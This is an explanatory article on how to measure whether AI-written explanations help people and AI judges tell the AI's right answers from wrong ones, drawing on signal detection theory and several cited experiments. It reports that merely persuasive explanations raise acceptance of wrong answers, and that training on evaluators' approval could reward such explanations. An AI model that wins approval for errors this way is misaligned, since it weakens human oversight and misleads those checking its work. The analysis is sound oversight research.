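# Measuring whether AI explanations help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones

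## Two ways an explanation can change an evaluator's verdict

AI systems often attach an explanation to an answer, such as a worked derivation, a summary of the model's reasoning or a paragraph of supporting facts. An evaluator, who may be a doctor, a student or another AI model, then decides whether to accept the answer. The explanation can help the evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can make the evaluator more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Researchers studying AI explanations need to distinguish these effects, but they cannot do so with some of the most common statistics in the field.

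Suppose a high-school graduate is judging an AI's answer to a physics problem from a university entrance exam. The problem is too hard for her, and she leans towards rejecting the answer, which is just a number. Then she sees half a page of working that ends in that number, and she accepts it. Her change of mind doesn't show that the working helped. If the number is wrong, the working led her to accept an error she was about to reject. Even if it is right, she might have accepted any other number that came with half a page of working. To find out whether the working helps, a researcher has to watch her, or people like her, judge many answers, some right and some wrong.

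Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment of this kind with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a short argument for each answer, which a language model had written afterwards. The first group accepted 57.3% of the answers and the second 66.0%. This rise, like the student's change of mind, is consistent with either effect.

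### The four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Every verdict falls into one of four cells, since the AI's answer is right or wrong and the evaluator accepts or rejects it. In the group that saw the arguments, 25 people judged eight answers each, and the published percentages convert into these counts:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI answer is right | 74 | 26 | 100 |
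| AI answer is wrong | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Four quantities come out of the table:

- The correct acceptance rate, H, is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts: 74 out of 100, or 74%.
- The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts: 58 out of 100, or 58%.
- AI accuracy, p, is the share of the AI's answers that are right: 100 out of 200, or 50%.
- Pooled accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, counting right and wrong answers together: (74 + 42) out of 200, or 58%.

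Pooled accuracy follows from the other three:

pooled accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

H and F describe how the evaluator treats each kind of answer. In this experiment, p reflects only the researchers' choice of problems, but in real use it reflects the AI.

The group without arguments had H = 60.4% and F = 54.2%. With arguments, acceptance was about 14 points higher for right answers and about 4 points higher for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call explanations of this kind "persuasive but not informative", and the rise in F is a reason to worry. But H rose more, so the gap between them widened from 6 points to 16. Each rate is based on only about 100 verdicts, so this 10-point change is roughly one standard error, even if we treat verdicts by the same person as independent. The experiment is too small to show whether these arguments helped people discriminate a little or not at all.

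Two error rates can move in opposite directions if they have different denominators. Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that are wrong. It was 43.9% (58 out of 132) with the arguments and 47.3% without them. False trust fell even though the false acceptance rate rose, because most of the extra acceptances went to right answers. False trust also depends on p. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, an evaluator with the same H and F would have had false trust of only 8%, without being any better at spotting errors.

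Other papers report the same four cells differently. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) classifies decisions by whether the person adheres to the AI's recommendation or overrides it, correctly or wrongly, and gives each cell as a share of all recommendations. Dividing the share of correct adherence by the AI's accuracy gives H. The paper also uses a small example to show why the overall acceptance rate is so uninformative. An AI gives ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person accepts seven of them, for an acceptance rate of 70%. If the person accepts the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person instead accepts all three wrong ones and four of the right ones, the acceptance rate is the same but only four decisions are correct.

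Researchers still report such rates. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither number accounts for whether the advice was right.

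### Informative and merely persuasive explanations

An explanation can help an evaluator by making an answer easier to check. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the route it has found. Without the highlighting, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it. With the highlighting, she can trace the route, which takes far less work than finding one. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is right. If it crosses a wall, the explanation fails to show that the answer is right, although some other route may still exist.

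An explanation like this is informative because it reads differently when the answer is wrong, whereas a merely persuasive explanation reads equally well either way. The arguments in the exam experiment could easily have been merely persuasive, because the prompt asked the language model to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The only sign of a wrong answer in the text would be any mistakes the model made while defending it.

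Explanations for wrong answers sometimes contradict themselves, and people notice. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people short factual questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The AI's wrong answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, so anyone who did the division could see that the share was only about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the comparison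 rests on three questions that may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on who is reading. A physicist could check the student's half page line by line and find the step that fails, while the student sees only formulas she recognises. Fok and Weld place explanations on a spectrum by how much checking they allow, and expect an explanation's position to vary with the person and the task as well as the explanation itself. They also argue that faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes the AI's own reasoning, is largely irrelevant to someone judging a single answer. For example, highlighting the words that led a model to label a review as positive may describe the model's process perfectly but do little to help the reader check the label.

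An informative explanation widens the gap between H and F, while a merely persuasive one raises both, which is blanket acceptance. In signal detection theory, the two effects are measured separately: d′ measures discrimination, and the criterion measures readiness to accept. Blanket acceptance was a known problem before chatbots made written explanations routine. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were, on three datasets. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

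Researchers can also vary persuasiveness deliberately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on the AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. They also took longer to decide when the explanation was persuasive, so extra time spent on an explanation is poor evidence that it helped.

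### Two study designs

Most experiments follow one of two designs. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call them concurrent and sequential.

In the concurrent design, which the exam experiment used, the evaluator sees the problem and the AI's answer together and gives one verdict. Each verdict falls into one of the four cells, so H, F and pooled accuracy can be calculated directly. In a common variant, used by Kim and colleagues, people answer a two-option question themselves with the AI's response in view, and agreeing with the AI counts as accepting. The meaning of a rejection depends on the options offered. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, could either use the AI's verdict or do more research. Someone who asks for more research has not said the verdict is wrong, so the "reject" column there mixes disbelief with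 caution.

With the concurrent design, researchers cannot tell what the evaluator would have thought alone. As Tejeda and colleagues point out, a person who agrees with the AI may have taken its advice or reached the same view independently.

The sequential design removes this ambiguity because the person answers first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual version, the judge-advisor system, in which the person makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Researchers who want to score reliance use the sequential design much more often than the concurrent one. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used the sequential design and 4 used the concurrent design, with some using both.

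If a study records people's first answers, researchers can measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Switching rates differ from H and F because they leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, while H and F are calculated from final answers and include those cases. Several scores of appropriate reliance use switching rates rather than H and F.

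People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on their first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, and give the advice less weight than they otherwise would. Many real workflows also show the AI's recommendation immediately, without asking for a first answer. Tejeda and colleagues estimated that answer instead of asking for it. Their participants classified noisy images, in some blocks with AI help and in others without. A statistical model used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty. It then used those estimates to predict what the person would probably have said alone in the aided blocks. The resulting estimates of reliance were close to what the researchers observed in a second group, tested with the sequential design.

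Neither design isolates the explanation's effect unless some evaluators see the AI's answer without an explanation. The AI's answer changes minds by itself, so in the sequential design the explanation can't be credited with every change between an evaluator's first and last answers. Comparing people with and without AI help has the same problem.

The concurrent design needs the no-explanation condition just as much, as the experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. Without an explanation, people agreed with 67.2% of right answers and 78.2% of wrong ones. They agreed more often with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. When the answer came with an explanation but no links to sources, people agreed with 78.2% of right answers and 82.8% of wrong ones. The explanations therefore raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers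 by about 5. Without the baseline, a reader could conclude that the explanations led people to prefer errors.

Studies arrange the comparison in different ways. Palod and colleagues put different people in each condition, so chance differences between small groups affect the result. Kim and colleagues showed every participant every kind of response, each on a different question, and shuffled which question got which kind. AI evaluators allow a tighter comparison because a model can judge the same item again with no memory of the last time. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with models that judge answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. One condition had no explanation, and another had generic filler that was written like an explanation but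 contained nothing about the item. The filler separates the effect of an argument for the answer from the effect of having more text.

### Who needs the distinction

Designers of decision aids usually have a person review an AI's output before a decision about a loan, a job or a diagnosis so that the person can catch the AI's errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) observe in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight that reliably reduces the risks of AI in high-risk settings. If F is the share of the AI's errors that the person accepts, the share caught is 1 − F. An explanation that raises F weakens this safeguard, even if users like reading it.

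Developers who train models on evaluators' approval have a related problem. If a good explanation is enough to win approval for a wrong answer, training will reward both the explanation and the error. This applies whether the evaluators are people or AI judges, which Cai and colleagues describe as increasingly common in training and evaluation.

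## How pooled accuracy hides harm on wrong answers

Researchers usually test an explanation by comparing how often evaluators reach the right verdict with and without it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, more than reported any other behavioural measure. But if the AI is mostly right, accuracy pooled across its right and wrong answers can rise even when the explanation leads evaluators to catch fewer of its mistakes.

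### How the AI's accuracy sets the weights

In the formula from the previous section, pH is the share of all answers that are right and accepted, and (1 − p)(1 − F) is the share that are wrong and rejected:

pooled accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Pooled accuracy is therefore a weighted average of two success rates, one for accepting right answers and one for rejecting wrong ones, and p sets the weights. The same formula applies to diagnostic tests, where the two rates are called sensitivity and specificity. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out, the weights depend on the share of sick people in the study, so overall accuracy may not carry over to a population with a different share.

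If an explanation changes H by ΔH and F by ΔF, and p stays the same, then

change in pooled accuracy = pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF

When an AI is right 90% of the time, each percentage point added to H, the share of right answers the evaluator accepts, raises her accuracy by 0.9 points. Each point added to F, the share of wrong answers she accepts, lowers it by only 0.1. Accuracy therefore improves as long as F rises by less than nine times as much as H. If an explanation raises H from 80% to 85% and F from 40% to 80%, the evaluator misses twice as many errors, but her accuracy rises by half a point.

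Pure blanket acceptance, where H and F both rise by δ, changes accuracy by (2p − 1)δ, which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result for an evaluator who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If she accepts a share A of the answers, her expected accuracy is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)A, which rises linearly with A. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting half the answers at random gives an accuracy of 50%, and accepting all of them gives 70%. An explanation that led her to accept everything would therefore raise her accuracy by 20 points, even though she would now accept every wrong answer.

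### An experiment with used-car prices

A recent experiment shows this happening with real evaluators. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none did so professionally. They saw photographs, specifications, the price and a verdict from an AI model given the same material. Three car experts determined the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 listings, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on 12 and wrong on 4, fixing p at 75%.

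There were four versions of the interface, each used by 60 people. The barest showed only the AI's overall verdict. A second version added two more verdicts, one that the model had reached from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. Mishra and colleagues call these modality-level advice, a modality being a kind of input. A third version showed the overall verdict with a short written explanation, and the richest showed all three verdicts, each with its own explanation. The published percentages convert into these counts:

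| Interface | Right AI verdicts accepted (of 720) | Wrong AI verdicts overridden (of 240) | Pooled accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict only | 488 (67.8%) | 105 (43.8%) | 61.8% |
| With photo and specification verdicts | 519 (72.1%) | 87 (36.3%) | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 517 (71.8%) | 96 (40.0%) | 63.9% |
| With both | 557 (77.4%) | 85 (35.4%) | 66.9% |

The richest interface has the highest accuracy in the last column, about 5 points above the barest, but people using it were worse at catching the AI's errors. The other two columns show that they accepted 69 more right verdicts and 20 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 49 correct decisions out of 960. There were three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so accepting more of both raised overall accuracy.

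Participants would have been even more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted every AI verdict instead of judging the cars themselves. That is higher than the average in any of the four groups. Across the experiment, they overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Almost anything that discouraged overriding would therefore have raised accuracy.

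Mishra and colleagues plotted the four groups with H on the horizontal axis and the share of errors caught, 1 − F, on the vertical axis. From the barest interface to the richest, H rises by 9.6 points and the share of errors caught falls by 8.4, so the line between them has a slope of −8.4/9.6, or −0.88. Accuracy stays constant along a line with slope −p/(1 − p), which is −3 when the AI is right 75% of the time. Moving right along any less steep line raises accuracy, so accuracy rises here. But the slope is also very close to −1, which is what we would see if an interface raised acceptance equally for right and wrong verdicts. The richest interface therefore did little more than make people agree with the AI more often. Better discrimination would have moved the group up and to the right.

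The gain in accuracy can also be split into two parts. The change pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF equals (2p − 1) times the average of ΔH and ΔF, plus half the difference between them. Here the first part, which comes from readier acceptance, is 4.5 points. The second, which comes from a slightly wider gap between H and F, is 0.6 points. So nearly nine tenths of the improvement would vanish with an AI that was right only half the time. (Subtracting F from H is a crude way to measure discrimination, and signal detection theory uses d′ instead.)

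### Explanations and separate verdicts had different effects

The fullest interface adds two features to the simplest one, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of explanations. But Mishra and colleagues tested every combination of the two features, which meant they could also compare everyone who saw explanations with everyone who did not.

Explanations raised acceptance of right verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. Overrides of wrong verdicts fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.515). The separate photo and specification verdicts raised acceptance of right verdicts by almost the same amount, from 69.8% to 74.7%, but overrides of wrong verdicts fell significantly, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040). The evidence that people caught fewer errors is therefore much weaker for the explanations than for the separate verdicts.

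The experiment does not show that the explanations were informative, because their effects on acceptance of right and wrong verdicts did not differ significantly. It also had less power to detect harm than benefit, since only a quarter of the trials had a wrong verdict. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations on the odds of overriding a wrong verdict runs from a 31% reduction to a 20% increase, so a sizeable reduction remains possible. All the wrong verdicts came from a pool of just 16 listings, and listings varied a good deal in difficulty.

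The preregistered result looks much more favourable. Mishra and colleagues predicted that explanations would increase "appropriate reliance", and the data supported this (one-sided p-value 0.025). But they defined appropriate reliance as the correctness of the final decision, which is the same as pooled accuracy. They are clear about this, and their own breakdown of the result reveals the problem. A reader who saw only the headline result could easily think that explanations had helped people decide when to trust the AI.

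The most striking numbers come from listings where the photo and specification verdicts agreed. The researchers made the AI's overall verdict right on 75% of listings both when these two verdicts agreed and when they conflicted, so agreement gave no information about whether the overall verdict was correct. Participants still treated it as reassurance. When they could see that the two verdicts agreed, they accepted 80.0% of right overall verdicts instead of 70.8%, and they caught only 25.0% of wrong ones instead of 37.5%. Acceptance of wrong verdicts (F) rose by more than acceptance of right ones (H), so the gap between the two shrank from about 8 points to 5. By this measure, people became worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on these listings, but pooled accuracy rose by 3.8 points, so a study that reported only accuracy would have recorded an improvement. When the two verdicts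 conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

### The same evaluators with a worse AI

The 75% in this experiment was a choice by the researchers. Mishra and colleagues note that greater adherence could lower accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI, and the formula shows how much depends on p. Putting the measured H and F for the barest and richest interfaces into it, and changing only p, gives the following:

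| AI accuracy (p) | Overall verdict only | Richest interface | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 65.4% | 73.2% | +7.8 points |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% | +0.6 points |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% | −3.9 points |

The gain turns into a loss at the value of p for which pΔH = (1 − p)ΔF, which is

break-even p = ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF)

It is near 47% for these two interfaces, about 33% for explanations alone, and about 55% for the separate verdicts alone. All three figures are imprecise because there were few wrong verdicts. An AI that is right 75% of the time overall can be right far less often on the hardest cases, even as little as 25% of the time, and those may be the cases where people most need to catch its errors.

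This calculation assumes that H and F stay the same when p changes. They would if evaluators judged each answer without considering how often the AI was right, and if the AI's errors were equally easy to spot at every level of accuracy. Either condition may fail. For example, a weaker AI may make cruder mistakes, which would be easier to catch with any interface.

People may also adjust to the AI's track record, but this seems to depend on whether they get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. Some chatbots had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the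 helpful chatbots 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful chatbots had no such advantage. They persuaded people 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the unhelpful ones. The car buyers received no feedback, so they might well have kept accepting the verdicts of a much worse AI. In a workplace where people soon discover mistakes, both H and F would probably fall as the AI got worse, and the table would overstate how often people accepted its errors.

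Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but not by as much as the added reliability warrants (*Transparent systems, opaque results*). In experiments with human annotators, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one version, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. If people checking an AI behave the same way, they will overlook a larger share of its errors as the errors become rarer, so F will rise as its weight in the formula, 1 − p, shrinks. An accurate AI could then make people much worse at catching errors with little effect on pooled accuracy.

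The 5-point gain is still a poor measure of what the interface does. The figures for other values of p are projections, so a researcher who wants to know what happens with a less accurate AI has to run the experiment with one.

### The study that brought the problem to attention

Bansal and colleagues suspected that the choice of AI in earlier research had made explanations look more helpful than they were. They listed eight studies in which explanations had improved people's performance, and in every one the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, they can improve a great deal just by agreeing with it more often.

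Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logical reasoning questions from a prep book for the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. On the review tasks, the bonus scheme discouraged blind agreement by paying extra for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach just by copying the AI.

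The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, given as a percentage. This is a stronger baseline than the recommendation alone, because confidence scores already give people some warning of likely errors. The other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, software or one of the researchers highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's label. For the law school questions, the explanations were one- or two-sentence arguments that the researchers had written or adapted from the prep book.

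Explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when the AI's label came with only a confidence score and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the label. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the pooled accuracy.

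The mix of questions helps explain how gains on the AI's right answers could cancel losses on its wrong ones. Of the 50 beer reviews, the AI got 42 right and 8 wrong, so a gain of 1 point on the reviews it got right was enough to offset a loss of 5 points on those it got wrong. It got 13 of the 20 law school questions right and 7 wrong, so offsetting the same loss took a gain of nearly 3 points. A null result for accuracy can therefore mean that an explanation has no effect on anyone, or that it makes people accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, and the two effects cancel in that sample.

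The book reviews did not follow the pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its chosen label were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were ones people could see for themselves. Participants were told after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned from a few obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. Some of their comments fit this, including one from a participant who said they had stopped taking the AI's advice after it led them to two wrong answers. The researchers proposed this account after seeing the results, as one of several possible reasons.

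The researchers also tried to fix the problem with adaptive explanations, which covered only the AI's preferred answer when it was confident and also made the case for its second choice when it was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Once suspicious, they still had to work out the right answer, and the method gave no warning when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants liked the adaptive explanations when the researchers had picked the highlights. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw this version found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

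Researchers often cite this study for the claim that explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Two of its three tasks support the claim, and other researchers have since re-analysed the data to ask whether the extra acceptance was a mistake.

### Why other single numbers fail too

Reporting how often people agreed with the AI does not solve the problem, because the agreement rate, A, combines agreement with right and wrong answers: A = pH + (1 − p)F. In the car experiment, A rose from 65% with the barest interface to 74% with the richest.

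Schoeffer and colleagues worked out exactly how much the agreement rate leaves open. Combining the formulas for A and for pooled accuracy gives

pooled accuracy = 2pH + (1 − p) − A

Once p and A are known, accuracy depends only on pH, the share of all answers that are right and accepted. Accuracy is highest when as many of the accepted answers as possible are right, and lowest when as many as possible are wrong. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), gives the case where p and A are both 66.7%, in which final accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

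The range of possible accuracy narrows as acceptance rises above the AI's accuracy. At 90% acceptance with the same AI, it runs from 56.7% to 76.7%. (Jakubik and colleagues report 43.3% to 77.7% for this case, but overriding a tenth of the recommendations can't lower accuracy by more than 10 points from the AI's own 66.7%.) The range also narrows as the AI improves. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, two evaluators with the same agreement rate can differ by at most 20 points in accuracy, even if one catches every error she can and the other catches none. With a perfect AI, accuracy equals the agreement rate. So as AI systems improve, pooled accuracy becomes less sensitive to whether evaluators catch the AI's errors, which is what a human check is supposed to do.

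The same accuracy can result from very different patterns of agreement with an AI. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who initially accept half its recommendations at random. Two different explanations each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, so they catch every error but also reject many right answers. With the second, they accept 90% and override only right answers, so they catch no errors. The first explanation might suit a setting where a missed error is disastrous, but the second would be useless there.

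Beating the AI's own accuracy is a stricter test, but people can pass it by luck. In a simulation by Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI gave 100 recommendations, 60 of them right, and an evaluator accepted 95 at random and overrode the other five. She was more accurate than the AI about 31% of the time, because only three of the five she overrode had to be wrong.

Another candidate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. This measure can stay the same while people accept more of the AI's errors, though it seems closer to what matters because it counts the errors they accept. In the car experiment, 135 of the 623 verdicts that people accepted with the barest interface were wrong (21.7%), compared with 155 of 712 with the richest (21.8%). Yet the share of the AI's errors that people accepted rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. For a given p, the measure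 depends only on the ratio of F to H, so it doesn't change when both rates grow in proportion.

Comparisons between studies are even less safe. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments in which the AI had been right 67.4% and 57.1% of the time. Wrong answers made up 33.2% of those accepted by one group in the first experiment and 36.1% of those accepted by the baseline group in the second, so the first group looks slightly better. But accepting answers at random would have given 32.6% and 42.9%, the rates at which the two AIs were wrong. The first group did no better than random acceptance, while the second did clearly better. The first group accepted about 85% of right answers (H) and 87% of wrong ones (F), and the second accepted about 67% and 50%.

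Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, that places a group's accuracy on a scale from 0, the lowest accuracy its agreement rate allows, to 1, the highest. Q ranks the two groups correctly, with 0.29 for the first and 0.53 for the second. But it doesn't fully separate discrimination from readiness to accept. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who accepts half the answers at random has a Q of 0.5, and one who accepts 70% of them at random has a Q of 0.3, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

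Published studies often contain enough information to get around these problems, even if they never report H and F. If a paper gives the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the pooled accuracy for a task with two options, a reader can rearrange the formula above to find H:

H = (pooled accuracy + A − (1 − p)) / 2p

F is then (A − pH)/(1 − p). For the barest interface in the car experiment, an accuracy of 61.8%, an agreement rate of 64.9% and an AI accuracy of 75% give an H of 67.8% and an F of 56.2%. Schoeffer and colleagues used the same relationships to recover the four outcomes for the first of their two older experiments, and they offer a free tool for the calculation.

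## Signal detection theory: discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory separates better discrimination from readier acceptance by using a simple model of how the evaluator decides. The model converts H and F into d′, which measures discrimination, and the criterion c, which measures readiness to accept.

### How the model works

When the student judges an answer to a physics problem, it feels more or less right to her, depending perhaps on whether the number has a plausible size or whether she recognises the formulas. Signal detection theory treats this feeling as a single quantity of evidence. Right answers tend to produce more evidence than wrong ones, but a wrong answer that looks convincing can produce more than a right answer that looks odd.

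In the standard version of the model, the evidence from wrong answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the evidence from right answers follows another with the same spread and a higher mean. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the standard deviation of both curves to 1 and the mean for wrong answers to 0. The mean for right answers is then d′, the distance between the two means. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the student cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, while if d′ is 3, the curves barely overlap.

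The student accepts an answer when its evidence exceeds some threshold, k. H is then the share of the right-answer curve that lies above k, and F is the share of the wrong-answer curve that lies above k. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

A researcher observes H and F and has to work backwards to d′ and k. The function z, the inverse of Φ, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

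d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so c = k − d′/2. Substituting for k and d′ gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the student is as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. A negative c means she accepts answers more readily, and a positive c means she needs more convincing. Both formulas fail if she accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the count in each of the four cells before calculating the rates.

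### Two explanations with the same pooled accuracy

Suppose that without an explanation the student accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones. Since z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5, her d′ is about 1 and her c is 0. A researcher then tries two kinds of explanation, with these results:

| | H | F | d′ | c | Pooled accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | Pooled accuracy, AI right 50% of the time |
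| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Explanation A | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77% | 67% |
| Explanation B | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 77% |

For explanation A, z(84%) is about 1 and z(50%) is 0. The difference is still 1, so A has not improved her discrimination, but it has lowered her criterion by half a standard deviation. For explanation B, z(77%) is about 0.74 and z(23%) is about −0.74, so d′ has risen to about 1.5 and her criterion is unchanged.

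If the AI is right 80% of the time, a researcher who looks only at pooled accuracy will see the same gain of about 8 points from both explanations. But out of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the student accepts 62 wrong answers with no explanation, 100 with A and 46 with B. She rejects 248 right answers with no explanation, 128 with A and 184 with B. If the AI is right only half the time, she is slightly less accurate with A than with no explanation, while B still raises her accuracy by about 8 points. Whether A is worth having therefore depends on how often the AI is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

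The example also shows why the model uses z. With A, the threshold moves and discrimination stays the same, but the gap between H and F still shrinks from 38 points to 34. The curves are lower towards their ends, so moving the threshold adds less to H, which was already high, than to F. Converting the rates into standard deviations corrects for this if the curves are normal and equally wide.

We can apply the same formulas to the used-car experiment. With the barest interface, d′ was about 0.31 and c about −0.31. With the richest interface, d′ was about 0.38 and c about −0.56. Discrimination was poor with both, and most of the difference between them is in the criterion. (These figures come from whole-group rates, which can give a somewhat different d′ from the average of individual participants' values.)

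### The ROC curve

An evaluator with a fixed d′ can reach many different pairs of H and F by becoming more or less lenient. Plotting these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, gives the ROC curve. (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radio engineering.) Rearranging the formula for d′ gives its equation:

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

With a d′ of 1, the student can accept 50% of right answers if she also accepts 16% of wrong ones. If she accepts answers more readily, these rates rise to 69% and 31%, then 84% and 50%, then 93% and 69%. Explanation A moves her along the curve through these points, while Explanation B moves her to a higher curve, on which she could accept 84% of right answers and only about 31% of wrong ones.

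The area under the curve summarises discrimination in one number. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0.5 for one who cannot discriminate, whose curve is the diagonal H = F. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer produces more evidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the model, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is about 0.76 for the student with no explanation or with A, and about 0.85 with B.

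A set of accept-or-reject verdicts gives only one point on the curve, and the rest has to be inferred from the normal model. Researchers can get more points by asking for ratings, say from 1 ("certainly wrong") to 6 ("certainly right"). Counting only a 6 as acceptance gives the point for a very strict evaluator, counting 5 and 6 gives the point for a more lenient one, and so on. The area under a curve drawn through these points can be calculated without assuming normal distributions.

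### More convinced, or less demanding?

H and F cannot establish that a lower criterion reflects a lower standard of proof. Suppose explanation A makes every answer, right or wrong, feel more convincing by half a standard deviation, and the student keeps her threshold where it was. Both curves move to the right by the same amount, and H and F change just as they would if the curves had stayed still and the threshold had fallen. The formula gives a c of −0.5 in either case.

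c describes how readily the evaluator accepts answers, but not why, and the reason matters when choosing a fix. If the explanation has made her careless, reminding her of the consequences of an error may help. If every answer now feels more convincing, she may believe she is being as strict as ever, and changing the explanation may work better.

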